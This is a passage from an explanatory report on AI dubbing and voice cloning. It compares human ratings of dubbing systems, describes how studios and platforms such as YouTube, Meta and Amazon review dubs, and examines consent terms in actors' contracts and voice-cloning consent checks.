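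Koudounas and colleagues also asked people to rate the four systems on dubbing, podcast and medical clips. Three native speakers of the non-English language, all with good English, judged each clip. They heard the original and the translations, rated features such as accuracy and naturalness, and chose the best version. The dubbing clips were 15 to 20 seconds of emotional dialogue, shown with the video. The podcast clips were 30-second extracts from the European Parliament's broadcasts, and the medical clips were 8 to 14 seconds of a doctor or patient speaking.

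| Material | Clips | Human version chosen as best | Overall score, human version | Overall score, best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubbing, English and Japanese | 50 | 100% | 4.97 | 3.17 |
| Podcasts into English from four languages | 24 | 50% | 4.72 | 4.89 |
| Podcasts from English into those four | 24 | 89% | 4.89 | 3.88 |
| Medical speech, English and Chinese | 40 | No human version | – | 4.27 |

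The two-step cascade and the human version were each the favourite for half of the podcast clips translated into English. In dubbing, no system came close to the human version. For medical speech, the three-step cascade was the favourite in 70% of cases, although it had failed on CVSS.

The automatic naturalness scores did not predict these preferences. Their correlations with the human ratings were close to zero or negative. In dubbing, one score had a correlation of −0.90 with how well the emotion matched, so systems with cleaner-sounding speech tended to convey the emotion worse. Qwen3-Omni had the best naturalness scores in the benchmark but averaged 2.30 overall in dubbing, behind both cascades. Speaker similarity was also a weak predictor. COMET, applied to a transcript of the dubbed speech, was the best predictor across all the material, with an average correlation of 0.82. For dubbing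 alone, measures of timing and intonation were better predictors than COMET.

Each of these correlations compares only four or five versions. With five, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. The naturalness scores failed in all three kinds of material, which makes that finding more convincing than the exact figures. None of the 46 measures reliably predicted whether medical terms, doses and instructions were correct, or whether raters would trust the translation if they were patients. A good COMPASS result would therefore be little reassurance that the pharmacist's fifteen milligrams had been translated correctly.

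### Kraken and the imperfect original

Futami and colleagues tested Kraken on 25 short video clips translated from Japanese into English. Three professional raters fluent in both languages scored each version from 1 to 5.

| Version | Speaker match | Emotion match | Translation | Audio quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 2.82 | 3.13 | 2.91 | 1.84 | 2.23 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 1.84 | 2.59 | 3.07 | 3.11 | 2.40 |
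| SeamlessM4T | 1.08 | 1.57 | 1.93 | 2.08 | 1.47 |
| Original clips | 3.52 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 4.96 | 4.56 |

The original clips scored almost 5 for everything except speaker match, where they scored 3.52. Futami and colleagues do not say who speaks in them, but Koudounas and colleagues took their dubbing clips from the same collection and call the human English version the "official dub". The raters were therefore probably comparing a Japanese performer with a different, English-speaking one. If so, the 3.52 reflects how well two actors' voices suited the same character, and the raters found Kraken's copy of the Japanese voice a worse match than another person's voice. Kraken's poor audio quality may have contributed to this.

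If the same person did speak both versions, the 3.52 would mean that raters don't give full marks even to a real voice when the language changes. Either way, the right benchmark for Kraken's 2.82 is the human version's 3.52, which is 0.70 points higher, rather than the maximum of 5. The score also doesn't measure how many viewers would recognise the speaker, because the raters judged how well the voices matched and did not have to identify anyone.

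### Listeners who can't check the original

The raters in both studies understood the original, unlike most people who need a dub. Evidence about ordinary audiences is less direct. Wahid and colleagues measured how viewers responded to the voices in their marketing videos, and Ma and colleagues did the same for their dubbed meeting. Neither study tested whether a natural voice makes people less likely to notice a mistranslation.

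Raters in the medical test could check translations against a written reference and a glossary. They chose the three-step cascade over Qwen3-Omni by 70% to 17%, even though Qwen3-Omni had scored much higher for naturalness on other recordings. Natural speech apparently did not outweigh everything else for them. Patients without the reference might choose differently.

A natural-sounding voice may make listeners less suspicious of a mistranslation, but clear speech also makes a wrong word easier to hear. Listeners might dismiss *anuncio* for *anunció* as a glitch in a choppy synthetic voice, but in a fluent voice it sounds like a different claim. Researchers could test this by playing the same mistranslations in a flat voice and a natural one to people who speak only Spanish, then asking what the chief executive said and whether anything seemed wrong. Some of the errors would need to sound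 odd, like the "plant for reading", because nobody could catch *Podemos descartar el cierre de cincuenta plantas* without the original, however it is spoken.

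## How studios and platforms review dubs before release

Someone who understands both languages can catch a sentence whose meaning has been reversed in translation before the audience hears it. A studio usually employs at least one such person, but on a video platform the job may fall to a creator who speaks only English.

### From script to finished studio dub

Suppose a studio is dubbing an American television drama about the car maker into Spanish. The chief executive is now a fictional character, and her line is "We can't rule out closing fifteen plants."

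A translator puts the script into Spanish while watching the finished picture. The script shows the intended words, so the translator doesn't have to tell "can" from "can't" by ear. A dialogue writer then adapts the Spanish to fit the time available and, in close-ups, the speaker's lip movements. One person often does both jobs. Where studios split them, the dialogue writer may work from a literal translation and know little English.

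The dubbing director casts actors whose voices suit the roles and guides them through each line. A sound engineer records several takes, and an editor fits the best ones to the picture. After a mixer adds the music and background sound, a quality control reviewer watches the programme and lists any lines the actors should record again.

Now suppose the translator leaves out a word and writes *Podemos descartar el cierre de quince plantas*, "we can rule out closing fifteen plants". The dialogue writer sees a normal Spanish sentence of about the right length. But the actor has to decide how to say it. If workers walk out over the closures in the next scene, she may ask the director why they are angry with a woman who has just ruled closures out. The director can then check with the translator.

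If the translator had written *cincuenta* (fifty) instead of *quince* (fifteen), the actor would have no reason to ask about it, because the scene plays the same way with either number. Somebody has to compare the Spanish with the English to catch that mistake. A bilingual reviewer with the original soundtrack could do so, but one told to listen only for clicks and late lines would probably miss both errors.

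### Which checks disappear

"Hybrid" dubbing covers many arrangements. In the one shown below, software translates and speaks while a bilingual editor corrects the script.

| Stage | Studio dub | Hybrid dub with synthetic voices | Fully automatic dub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A translator works from the script and picture | The editor corrects the software's draft | Software only |
| Adaptation for timing | A dialogue writer may notice a line that contradicts the story | The editor may check what the software cut | Software only |
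| Casting | The director chooses the voices | The producer chooses stock voices or clones | The platform's software supplies the voice |
| Direction and recording | Actors and the director can question a line | Nobody performs the line, though the editor may have the software speak it again | Software only |
| Quality control | A reviewer watches the finished dub | A reviewer may listen to all of it or to a sample | The creator may listen to a preview |

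In the hybrid process, a good bilingual editor still provides the main protection against wrong numbers and missing negatives, but there is no actor to ask why the character says the line. A mispronunciation, such as *anuncio* for *anunció*, can also get through if the editor approves the script and nobody listens to the dub.

Reviewers also need the recording from before any audio cleanup for comparison. Harmon (2026) points out in *Fix the Source Speech Before You Caption, Dub, or Clip* that problems in the original dialogue carry through to every later step, and advises producers to check that cleaning up the sound hasn't changed what someone said. A filter that removes the van noise from the pharmacist's video might also remove the end of "fifteen", and a reviewer who hears only the cleaned version could then approve "fifty".

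Editors who correct a dub have to correct the subtitles too. Stone (2026), in *Multilingual Audio Is Becoming a Streaming Workflow, Not Just a Dubbing Task*, argues that streaming companies should connect translation, voice, subtitles and review. Otherwise an editor could restore the missing *no* in the Spanish dub while viewers still read in the Spanish subtitles that closures are ruled out.

### YouTube's default settings

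YouTube turns automatic dubbing on by default for eligible creators. When they upload a video, it generates dubs and publishes them according to the channel's settings. Creators who want to listen first must choose "Publish manually". PPC Land describes another option, to review only the languages that YouTube marks as experimental, in which case dubs in all other languages are published without the creator hearing them first.

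Creators can change these settings on a phone, but they need a computer to preview, publish or delete a dub in YouTube Studio, the site for managing a channel. They can also read a transcript of the dub there, but YouTube states on its help page that they "cannot edit automatic dubs". In May 2026 YouTube said it was building tools for creators to adjust their dubs.

Suppose a viewer tells the pharmacist that the Spanish dub gives the limit as fifty milligrams. The pharmacist has several ways to respond, none of which changes just the one word:

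- Unpublish the Spanish dub, which hides it from viewers but allows the pharmacist to republish it later.
- Delete it permanently.
- Replace it with a dub made elsewhere.
- Correct the video's language setting, which makes YouTube generate the dubs again. This helps only if the setting was wrong.
- Cut the sentence from the video. Rijo writes that YouTube announced in August 2025 that creators could edit auto-dubbed videos in its Studio Editor, with the dubs regenerated to match. English-speaking viewers would then lose the correct dose.

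YouTube may also regenerate dubs later to improve their quality. A new version could fix the dose but introduce an error into a sentence a Spanish-speaking friend had already checked. The help page doesn't explain whether creators who publish manually must approve the new version, or whether YouTube shows them what changed. An approval therefore needs to identify the exact soundtrack the reviewer heard.

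YouTube may also dub older videos, including some with outdated advice. For example, a pharmacist might have forgotten a 2017 video that gives a limit doctors have since lowered. Even a perfect Spanish translation could then spread the old advice to a new audience.

YouTube won't automatically dub videos longer than 120 minutes, so Fridman's three-hour interview with Zelensky would not qualify. It also has filters to avoid dubbing music and silent video diaries. None of the exclusions on its help page depends on how much harm a mistranslation could do, so a video about drug doses can qualify.

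### Previewing an unfamiliar language

The pharmacist plays the Spanish preview before publishing and can easily notice a long silence, a burst of noise or a voice that sounds like somebody else. The pharmacist may recognise *miligramos* but does not know that *cincuenta* means fifty.

The transcript helps a little more. If the dose appears as "50", anyone can spot the mistake. If the dose is spelled out as *cincuenta*, the pharmacist can paste the sentence into a translation program and see "fifty". This is a form of back-translation, so it has the weaknesses described earlier, and it checks only the written words.

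Few creators could check their dubs in every language. YouTube lists 20 languages into which it can dub an English video. Listening to all 20 dubs of a ten-minute video would take 200 minutes, and most people would understand only a small part of what they heard.

Slang is even harder. Buddhika Kottahachchi, who leads the product, told creators that YouTube is at the "bleeding edge of culture" and that its models are "usually playing catch-up". PPC Land suggests that creators who use many new words preview their dubs. But a creator would have to know how Brazilian gamers talk to judge whether a gaming joke works in Portuguese.

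YouTube also suggests checking viewing figures by language and, if they are low, changing the video, for example by speaking more clearly or avoiding overlapping speech. Checking the figures may reveal a dub that people find unpleasant to hear, but it will rarely reveal a translation error such as a wrong dose.

### Meta's opt-in translations

On Facebook, creators have to request a translation before they publish a reel (a short video). They tap "Translate your voice with Meta AI" and can separately choose to add lip sync and to review the translation before it is published. If they choose review, Meta notifies them when the translation is ready. Rejecting the translation doesn't affect the original reel.

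| | YouTube automatic dubbing | Meta AI translations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a dub | On by default for eligible creators | The creator turns it on |
| Review before publication | Optional | Optional |
| If the translation is wrong | Unpublish or delete the dub | Reject or remove the translation, or report the error |
| The creator's own dubs | Allowed | Up to 20 audio tracks per reel for Facebook Pages |
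| Number of speakers | No limit on the help page | Up to two on Facebook |

9to5Mac (2025) describes the option to report errors and adds that creators can keep a translation but remove the altered lip movements. If a word is wrong, they can either accept the translation or do without it, as on YouTube. Creators with a Facebook Page can also upload their own corrected dub and replace it later, but they have to produce it first.

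Meta's guidance, last updated in October 2025, sets a limit of two speakers. YouTube's help page sets no such limit, but Kottahachchi warns that overlapping voices can cause the software to attribute words to the wrong person. Meta leaves the review to whoever posts the reel, so a guest may never hear the translation.

Opting in makes a dub less likely to surprise its creator, but a creator who doesn't speak the language still can't understand the preview. This problem grows as Meta adds languages. Meta (2025) began with languages that many creators in the Americas might know, then added Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi and Kannada in January 2026. In June it announced Arabic, Indonesian, French, Thai and Vietnamese for Facebook.

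### Amazon's trials on Prime Video

In May 2024, Joel Gómez Jiménez and other actors criticised the sound of the Spanish dubs of Korean dramas on Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, after allegations that the voices were AI-generated. The OECD's *Amazon Prime Video Accused of AI-Generated Voice Dubbing* (2024) records the dispute, but its summary is also AI-generated, so it is poor evidence of how Amazon made those dubs.

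In 2025, Amazon announced a trial of AI-aided dubbing in English and Latin American Spanish on 12 licensed films and series, including *El Cid: La Leyenda* and *Long Lost*. Amazon said it would use AI-aided dubbing only on titles without dubbing support, and that localisation professionals would work with the AI "to ensure quality control". It didn't explain which stages they would check or whether they could stop a release. The announcement doesn't mention cloning the original actors' voices, so the trial is evidence about AI dubbing in general.

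On Friday 28 November 2025, viewers began posting about Japanese animation with English dubs that Prime Video had marked "AI beta". Hodgkins reports in *Amazon Streamed AI English Dubs on Banana Fish* that the series *Banana Fish* and *Pet* and the film *No Game, No Life Zero* had AI dubs in both English and Latin American Spanish. *Vinland Saga* had an AI dub only in Spanish.

Aftermath reported that Amazon had removed the English versions of *Banana Fish* and the *No Game, No Life* film by Monday morning. By Wednesday, Amazon had also removed the English dub of *Pet* and every Spanish dub except the one for *Vinland Saga*. Prime Video did not answer Aftermath's request for comment before publication.

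Amazon seems to have broken its own rule with one of the dubs. Stuff (2025) wrote that the AI versions appeared only on series that had never had a dub. But Hodgkins reports that Sentai Filmworks, an American distributor, had shown *No Game, No Life Zero* in cinemas with an English dub in 2017 and released it on home video in 2018. The credits on Prime Video still named Sentai's cast, although viewers heard different voices. Hodgkins's account is more convincing because it gives the release history. Amazon may have meant only that it had no dub of its own to stream, but its announcement described titles that "would not have been dubbed otherwise".

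Sentai said it had not known about the AI dub in advance. Kadokawa, a Japanese publisher, said it had not approved an AI dub "in any form". (A Kadokawa subsidiary is the majority owner of Hodgkins's outlet, Anime News Network.) So at least one company with an interest in the film apparently could not review the English before viewers heard it. It isn't clear whether localisation professionals checked these dubs, as Amazon had promised for its original trial.

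### Complaints about acting and complaints about translation

Most of the specific complaints were about performance. Engadget's *Amazon halts AI anime dub 'beta' after widespread ridicule* described the English dubs as having no emotion or convincing intonation in dramatic moments. The voice actor Nick Huber called the *Banana Fish* dub "lifeless" and said its intonations were "all wrong". Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Quietly Removes AI-Generated English Dub from Anime Shows Following Fan Backlash* also mentioned inconsistent pronunciation.

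Stuff called the dubs "often simply incorrect" without giving an example. The phrase could equally refer to mistranslated lines, mispronounced names or the wrong emotion, so it doesn't establish that the dubs changed what the characters said.

The translations may have been inaccurate even though few viewers complained about them. English speakers can hear at once that a frightened character sounds bored, but they can't tell that a line is mistranslated unless they know Japanese or have a reliable translation. Viewers could have compared the *Banana Fish* dub with its English subtitles and spotted a possible error where the two differed, but the comparison wouldn't have shown which version was right.

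The withdrawal shows that a public outcry can get a badly acted dub removed within days. A well-acted dub that reverses the meaning of a line might stay up much longer. Companies that rely on complaints for quality control will therefore tend to learn about bad voice acting before they learn about translation errors.

Amazon has since divided the work differently on *Maxton Hall*, a German romance series. People translated and recorded the English dialogue, and Amazon then used AI and visual effects to match the on-screen actors' lips to it. TechSpot's *Amazon's Prime Video is using AI to make dubbed actors' mouths match* (2026) reports that the altered version covers the first two seasons, with the third due in early December 2026. This arrangement keeps human dubbing actors, who can still question a line. Amazon has promised "creative oversight" but hasn't explained how much of the process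 is automatic.

### Cheaper dubs and lost knowledge

Dubbing software can add a language without another cast, director and studio. Producers can then dub a weekly chemistry lesson or an old film whose likely Spanish-speaking audience is too small to pay for a human dub. For people who can't read subtitles comfortably, an imperfect dub may be the only practical way to follow the lesson or film.

Audience figures support the claim that people want dubs. Rijo reports that in YouTube's two-year pilot, more than 25% of watch time came from languages other than the video's main one, and views of the chef Jamie Oliver's channel tripled. But people recorded those soundtracks, so the pilot doesn't show how many viewers would have accepted a synthetic voice. In February 2025, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said that viewers choosing a dubbed language accounted for more than 40% of watch time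 on videos with dubbed audio. That figure is better evidence about synthetic voices, but it combines human and automatic dubs. Both watch-time figures come from YouTube itself.

Dubbing actors fear that cheap dubs will also replace work that producers would have paid for. TheWrap's *For Voice Actors, the Race Against AI Has Already Begun* reports that the series *Vanda* turned to AI for cheaper and faster dubbing. It also quotes Keith Arem, who runs a company that records voices for video games, as estimating that about a quarter of the overseas clients Arem works with on localisation had said they expected to lose projects to AI. The estimate covers only the expectations of one producer's contacts, so it can't show how many jobs have been lost. The OECD incident monitor's July 2025 entry, *Voice Actors Warn of AI Threat to Dubbing Industry and Demand Safeguards*, treats job losses and lower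 quality as credible risks, but notes that the news report it assessed did not document actual job losses.

Actors and translators also argue that a dubbing team brings knowledge that a script doesn't contain. Anime Corner's *Amazon Adds AI Generated English Dub for Banana Fish* reproduces a post in which the voice actor Daman Mills credited sound engineers, directors and writers as well as actors. Mills also objected to using AI on a series with "one of the best depictions of a queer relationship in anime". A writer adapting such a story may have to decide how much affection to put into an English line when the Japanese leaves it unspoken. An actor can then convey that affection without adding a word, but if software makes the line too cool, two people in love might sound like friends.

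Zamaraeva and colleagues' study of Soviet comedies supports part of this argument, because the models translated famous lines much better when given short explanations. The result suggests that one knowledgeable person could supply much of the cultural knowledge in notes, without a full dubbing team. Notes may help less with the performance, where raters in tests by Koudounas and colleagues always preferred the human dub.

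Whether an AI dub is an improvement depends on what viewers would have had without it. *Banana Fish* had been on Prime Video with English subtitles since 2018, so Amazon could reasonably argue that nobody was about to pay for a human English dub. Mills wanted Amazon to pay for one, which it could presumably afford. An AI soundtrack could also make a later human dub less likely, because a distributor would be paying to replace something it already had.

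In a chemistry lesson, accurate formulas would help viewers more than a moving performance. Paying one bilingual chemist to compare the dub with the original would restore the most important check for a small fraction of the cost of a studio dub.

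## How consent is asked for, limited and verified

Only the lecturer can decide whether to be heard in Spanish, even if a bilingual chemist has confirmed that the dub gives the right formulas. Companies often ask for this consent with a single signature or ticked box, although a cloned dub needs several permissions and the speaker might want to grant some and refuse others.

### Four permissions

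The pharmacist from Ohio could agree to be filmed and refuse everything else. The table separates the permissions, with invented terms for each.

| Permission | What the pharmacist might allow | What withdrawing it could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| To record | A ten-minute English video for a health channel | The channel takes the video down |
| To build a clone | One dubbing company makes a clone and keeps it for a year | The company deletes the clone |
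| To speak a given text in a given language | A Spanish dub of that video, from a script that a bilingual pharmacist has checked | The channel removes the dub, though copies may survive elsewhere |
| To train other models | The company uses the recording to improve its speech recognition | The company leaves the recording out of future training, but existing models keep what they learned |

A clone can speak any text, so permission to build one doesn't settle what it may be used for. Using a speaker's recordings for training is a separate matter. They might improve a voice that sounds nothing like the speaker, who then couldn't tell by listening that the recordings had been used.

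Some contracts already make these distinctions. SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen actors, says in its *Member Message* that its 2025 advertising contracts require advertisers to get a performer's consent before they create a digital replica and informed consent before they use it. "Digital replica" is the contracts' term for a computer-made copy of a voice or likeness. The union says these contracts also contain its first restrictions on training AI models with performers' work.

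### Scope, payment and withdrawal

The scope of consent is the languages, texts, uses and period that a person's permission covers. A form that simply lets a company dub someone's voice limits none of these. The pharmacist could instead allow Spanish and Portuguese dubs of one video, on one channel, until the end of 2027. The form should also cover later versions, since YouTube may regenerate a dub after the creator has approved it.

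If consent has an expiry date, the contract needs a rule for dubs that are already public. The speaker may want them withdrawn, while a distributor that paid for a Spanish version will want to keep showing it. A contract could require the company to delete the voice clone after a year but allow the finished dub to be shown for as long as the English film is.

Payment can be divided the same way, with separate fees for the recording session, the clone and each language. A creator who wants more viewers may be happy to have the dub without a fee, but that doesn't mean the dubbing company should also get training rights for free.

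Withdrawing consent works best before anyone has generated speech with the clone. Deleting a clone stops new dubs but doesn't remove clips that viewers have reposted, and undoing training is even harder. According to heise online's *Clauses in Netflix's new voice actor contract unlawful*, the German law firm Spirit Legal argues that nobody can completely delete voice data from an AI system with current technology, which makes a right to withdraw consent nearly worthless. A company could train a new model without the recording, but few would do so for one performer.

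Lawyers for 25 French dubbing actors take a broader view of withdrawal, arguing that performers can revoke consent if someone changes their performance so much that it loses the spirit of the original (del Amo, 2026, *El doblaje español planea actuar frente a la clonación con IA*). A dub that turns a warning into a reassurance might well meet that test.

### Agreeing to words in a language you don't understand

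Informed consent normally means knowing what you are agreeing to. The pharmacist doesn't understand the Spanish dub, so it seems they can't give informed consent to it.

But novelists sell translation rights for languages they can't read, and few people would call those contracts uninformed. The novelist knows what the original says and relies on a publisher and a translator to render it properly. A novelist who sells Japanese rights approves the way the translation will be produced, without approving each sentence.

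A translated novel usually carries the translator's name, but a cloned dub sounds like the speaker's own words. The speaker therefore needs better assurance than a novelist does that somebody competent has checked the dub.

The speaker also needs to know what will be translated. A film actor has already performed the English script and can agree to a faithful Spanish version of it. A podcaster who leaves automatic dubbing on agrees to translations of episodes that don't exist yet, perhaps into 20 languages and with no reviewer for any of them.

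People can give informed consent to a faithful translation into a language they don't understand, as long as they know which languages the consent covers, who will check the translation and how to get mistakes corrected. That consent doesn't extend to an unfaithful translation.

Speakers can make this more than a formality by choosing the reviewer themselves. The pharmacist could ask a Spanish-speaking colleague to listen to the final soundtrack and explain the translator's choices in English, and could give that colleague the power to reject it. The pharmacist could then decide, without knowing any Spanish, whether to address patients formally or whether a replacement joke is acceptable. A reviewer employed by the dubbing company could do the same work, but would have more reason to approve a nearly finished dub.

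### American actors and foreign-language dubs

Until recently, the main contract for American film and television actors let studios use cloned voices for dubbing as they wished. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) was otherwise fairly strict about digital replicas. A producer needed an actor's consent to create one and had to give 48 hours' notice of the session, or notice on hiring if the actor was hired later than that. The producer also needed consent to use the replica for new material, and had to provide a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". The actor had to sign or initial this consent separately, so a general clause elsewhere in the contract wasn't enough.

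Producers had to negotiate separately to reuse the replica in another film. They couldn't get the actor's consent to reuse at the time of hiring, except for named projects in a group such as a trilogy. If a replica performed scenes the actor would otherwise have played in person, the producer generally had to pay for the days of work it replaced.

None of these consent rules applied when a studio adjusted an actor's voice "to a foreign language" or altered the lips to match. The studio could make an American star speak Spanish in a copy of the star's own voice without asking. Producers could argue that stars had never had a veto over Spanish dubs and that the software only changed how they were made, but audiences never mistook a Spanish actor's voice for the star's.

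SAG-AFTRA and the studios' negotiating body reached a new agreement on 2 May 2026, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). Union members approved it on 4 June, according to SAGindie's *NOTICE* (2026), and Screen Daily reported that 91.4% voted in favour. The contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030.

The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes the new rule on dubbing as a reversal of the old one. Under the new rule, producers need the performer's consent to use a digital replica to dub a performance into another language. The rule applies to productions whose principal photography, the main period of filming, starts on or after 1 July 2027. It therefore doesn't cover any older film in a studio's library, or a drama that starts filming on 28 June 2027, even if its Spanish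 dub comes out in 2029.

The agents' association lists no exceptions, but its document is a summary for agents, written before the vote, and doesn't replace the contract. The 2023 wording contains several exceptions that could matter if they remain:

- Producers could change dialogue without consent where a sale to a particular market required it, for example to suit a country's cultural norms. An actor might then approve a dub but have no say when the studio softens a line.
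- They could alter an actor's lips to fit another language. The association mentions consent only for dubbing with a digital replica, which may leave studios free to alter the lips to match a human dubbing actor.
- They needed no consent where a soundtrack remained "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". A studio could claim that a faithful translation meets this description, although that would defeat the purpose of the new rule. The 2026 agreement makes the claim harder by counting only scripts that the actor received by the last day of performing the scene, which would normally exclude a Spanish script written afterwards.

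Under the 2023 text, an actor could take a breach to arbitration but could win only money, not the removal of a dub. The 2026 agreement also bars producers from using a replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work. Dubbing with a replica will need consent, so a strike should stop it.

SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for TV Animation* (2025) confirms that voice actors in animation become eligible for residuals if a producer digitally alters their performance into a foreign language. Residuals are the payments performers receive when a work is shown again or sold elsewhere, and the amount in this case depends on how widely the foreign-language version is distributed. Eligibility doesn't itself give the actor a right to refuse the dub. Ray's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (2026) reports that members approved successor contracts with further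 AI protections in October 2026, with 94.5% in favour.

Actors have much less control over the use of their performances to train AI. In 2023, film and television producers promised only to meet the union regularly to discuss payment for this use. The 2026 agreement adds that a producer must notify the union after selling an outside company a licence to train a publicly available, commercial AI system on union members' performances. The union can then ask for a meeting about the licence. According to the agents' association, the duty to notify doesn't cover a studio that trains its own system, and the individual actor has no veto.

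### German dubbing actors and Netflix

On 30 April 2025, Netflix and the actors' union BFFS agreed on AI rules for German dubbing, set out in BFFS's *Netflix-KI-Regelung Synchron-Schauspiel* (2025). The rules require an actor's separate and explicit consent to use a copy of their recognisable voice in a role they weren't hired for. They also require this consent to use the actor's recordings to generate a synthetic voice that doesn't resemble anyone's voice.

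A later clause covers AI systems in general. The actor grants whatever consent the law requires for Netflix to work with powerful AI systems, optimise them, improve their quality and keep using them for its purposes. Optimising a system with recordings could easily include training, although the clause doesn't use that word. The separate consents for copies and synthetic voices still apply under this clause.

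The voice actors' association VDS objected when the clause appeared in the contract Netflix requires for dubbing work. German voice actors had begun a boycott by 3 February 2026, according to Reuters' *German voice actors boycott Netflix over AI training concerns* (2026). Netflix replied in a letter that their concerns came from a "misunderstanding" of how it planned to use the recordings, The Express Tribune (2026) reported.

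VDS then commissioned the opinion from Spirit Legal. The firm argued that the general clause is invalid because it doesn't define a specific use, and that it undermines the separate consents. It also objected that actors must accept or refuse the contract as a whole. According to heise online, Netflix would hold the rights for at least 50 years without further payment. VDS said that Netflix had threatened to offer only subtitles if actors didn't sign.

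BFFS defended its agreement and warned that actors who joined the boycott would lose roles and fees. It has more than 4,300 members, against fewer than 700 in VDS, but VDS represents only voice professionals. BFFS commissioned its own review from the copyright scholar Wandtke (2026), whose *Gutachterliche Ueberpruefung des Gutachtens von Spitit Legal* examined the copyright and personality rights at stake. According to heise online's *Netflix Dubbing*, he concluded that Spirit Legal had relied on "incorrect legal premises" and that the agreement improved the actors' legal position. According to Galaxus' *Netflix, AI and dubbing artists*, BFFS board member Till Völger stressed that actors keep control over their own voices and that Netflix has promised not to use fully automated dubbing.

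Each side paid for the legal opinion that supports it, and heise online noted that there was no case law on such clauses in dubbing contracts. Both sides have some support in the text, which protects actors fairly well against the use of their copied voice in a new role but makes permission to improve Netflix's AI systems part of the contract they must sign to work. The rule on synthetic voices is less clear. If Netflix trained a system on thousands of actors and it produced a new voice, each actor could claim that Netflix had used their recordings to make it, and Netflix could reply that no single actor's recordings had produced it.

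Some voice actors have lost roles because they refused to sign AI clauses. Natascha Geisler was the German voice of Jennifer Lopez until she refused one, according to TV-Media's *Ärger mit Netflix*. *Netflix schafft sich ab* (Peters, 2026) reported that Netflix replaced the regular German voices in *Lupin* and *Diplomatische Beziehungen* (*The Diplomat*) in November 2026 because of the dispute over these clauses. Actors who depend on a long-running role can hardly regard signing as a free choice.

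On 3 September 2026, VDS announced a complaint asking the German competition authority to examine whether Netflix abuses its market position. VDS is also supporting several actors' complaint to Berlin's data protection authority, according to *Netflix unter Druck* (Hesse, 2026). *Netflix faces German complaints over AI voice training* (Crofts, 2026) reported that Netflix said the complaint "lacked merit".

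Matti Klemm, the German voice of Jason Momoa, announced in November that he would sue Netflix. He says data he obtained from the company shows it had already trained AI systems on his recordings without his knowledge or consent. Netflix answered that it uses AI lawfully and that copying a voice requires explicit consent, according to medianet's *Deutsche Stimme von Jason Momoa will wegen KI-Training Netflix klagen* (2026). Klemm's complaint, however, is about training rather than copying. It also concerns past use, so a court might decide the case without ruling on the new clause. *Netflix調高德語配音分潤 未設防AI訓練再掀產業爭議* (林, 2026) reported that Klemm planned to file by the end of the year.

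Netflix and BFFS have agreed on better pay from 1 January 2027. The annual pool for successful productions will rise from €475,000 to €750,000, and Netflix will contribute to pensions for dubbing work it commissions. *Netflix zahlt Sprechern mehr, der KI-Streit bleibt* (Schock, 2026) puts the share for the most successful series at about €71,000, which its whole German cast would divide. This money is not payment for the use of recordings in AI systems, and the disputed clause remains.

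### What Spanish actors obtained

Spanish actors got further with their studios. In 2025, Pasave, an alliance of most of the country's dubbing and voice-over unions, pressed studios into adding anti-AI clauses to their contracts. Del Amo, who writes for a Madrid dubbing school, credits the actors' unity for the change but doesn't quote the clauses, so it is unclear whether the clauses forbid voice cloning, AI training or both, and whether an actor can waive them.

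Such a clause binds the studio that signs it, but not a stranger who copies a voice from a finished film. Del Amo's sources describe "dozens" of cloned Spanish voices on websites, which usually delete them after a complaint but soon offer them again. Claudio Serrano, the Spanish voice of Batman, said one site had advertised his name and picture with a sample of his cloned voice. Pasave is considering legal action. In France, two sites removed clones after 25 actors complained, but the actors are still seeking €20,000 each.

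### How products check for consent

Because a stranger can clone a voice from a recording, the maker of the cloning software may be the only company that can ask whether the speaker agreed. It can check this in several ways.

| Check | What happens | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked box | The user declares that they have permission | Whether the speaker knows anything about it |
| Spoken consent sentence | The speaker reads out a statement and software checks the words | Who spoke, and whether they understood the terms |
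| Voice match | Software compares the statement with the recordings for the clone | Whether the statement came from a live person |
| Human review | An employee checks identity and paperwork, and may contact the speaker | Whether later dubs stay within the terms |

A ticked box records a user's promise that the speaker has consented, which may help once a dispute arises but does little to prevent one. In 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports reviewed voice-cloning products from six companies and found that four relied on a tick box or a similar declaration. The other two made unauthorised cloning harder. The companies may have changed their checks since.

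Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) demonstrates a spoken check. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, calls it a "voice consent gate". It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes two new sentences. In one, the speaker consents to the use of their voice with a named cloning model. The other is about an everyday topic such as the weather and adds a wider range of speech sounds.
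2. The speaker reads both aloud. Hugging Face recommends accepting only live microphone recordings, not uploaded files.
3. A speech recognition program checks that the words match.
4. If they do, the cloning software starts and uses the same recording as its sample of the voice.

Using a new consent sentence each time makes it harder to reuse an old recording. The software also learns the voice from the spoken consent itself, which ties the clone to that statement. Hugging Face acknowledges that somebody could still produce the sentence with another speech program, and suggests comparing voices or checking microphone data as possible improvements.

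Once the gate opens, though, the demonstration lets the user type any text for the clone to speak. The speaker has agreed to the clone but hasn't approved anything it will say. A dubbing company could have the pharmacist read a narrower statement, such as "I agree to a Spanish dub of today's painkiller video in my voice", and then block use of the clone for other videos and languages.

A voice match compares the voice in the consent recording with the voice in the video. The company has to choose how alike they must be, because a strict threshold may reject a speaker with a cold and a lenient one may accept someone who sounds similar. A good clone may also pass, so a match alone can't show that the speaker was present.

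Human reviewers can ask about things that software can't easily determine, such as whether the speaker understood the consent form or felt free to refuse it. They are most useful if they reach the speaker directly, using contact details that didn't come from the person who wants the clone. No platform could afford human review of every video on millions of channels, but it could review those that clone the voices of public figures, children and people who have died.

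These checks all happen before anyone uses the cloned voice, but SAG-AFTRA's video game contract adds one afterwards. Within 90 days of a game's release, an employer must report which characters used a digital replica and how it calculated the performer's pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. A similar report for dubs could list every language and version, so that speakers could compare what a company published with what they had allowed.

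### Interview guests

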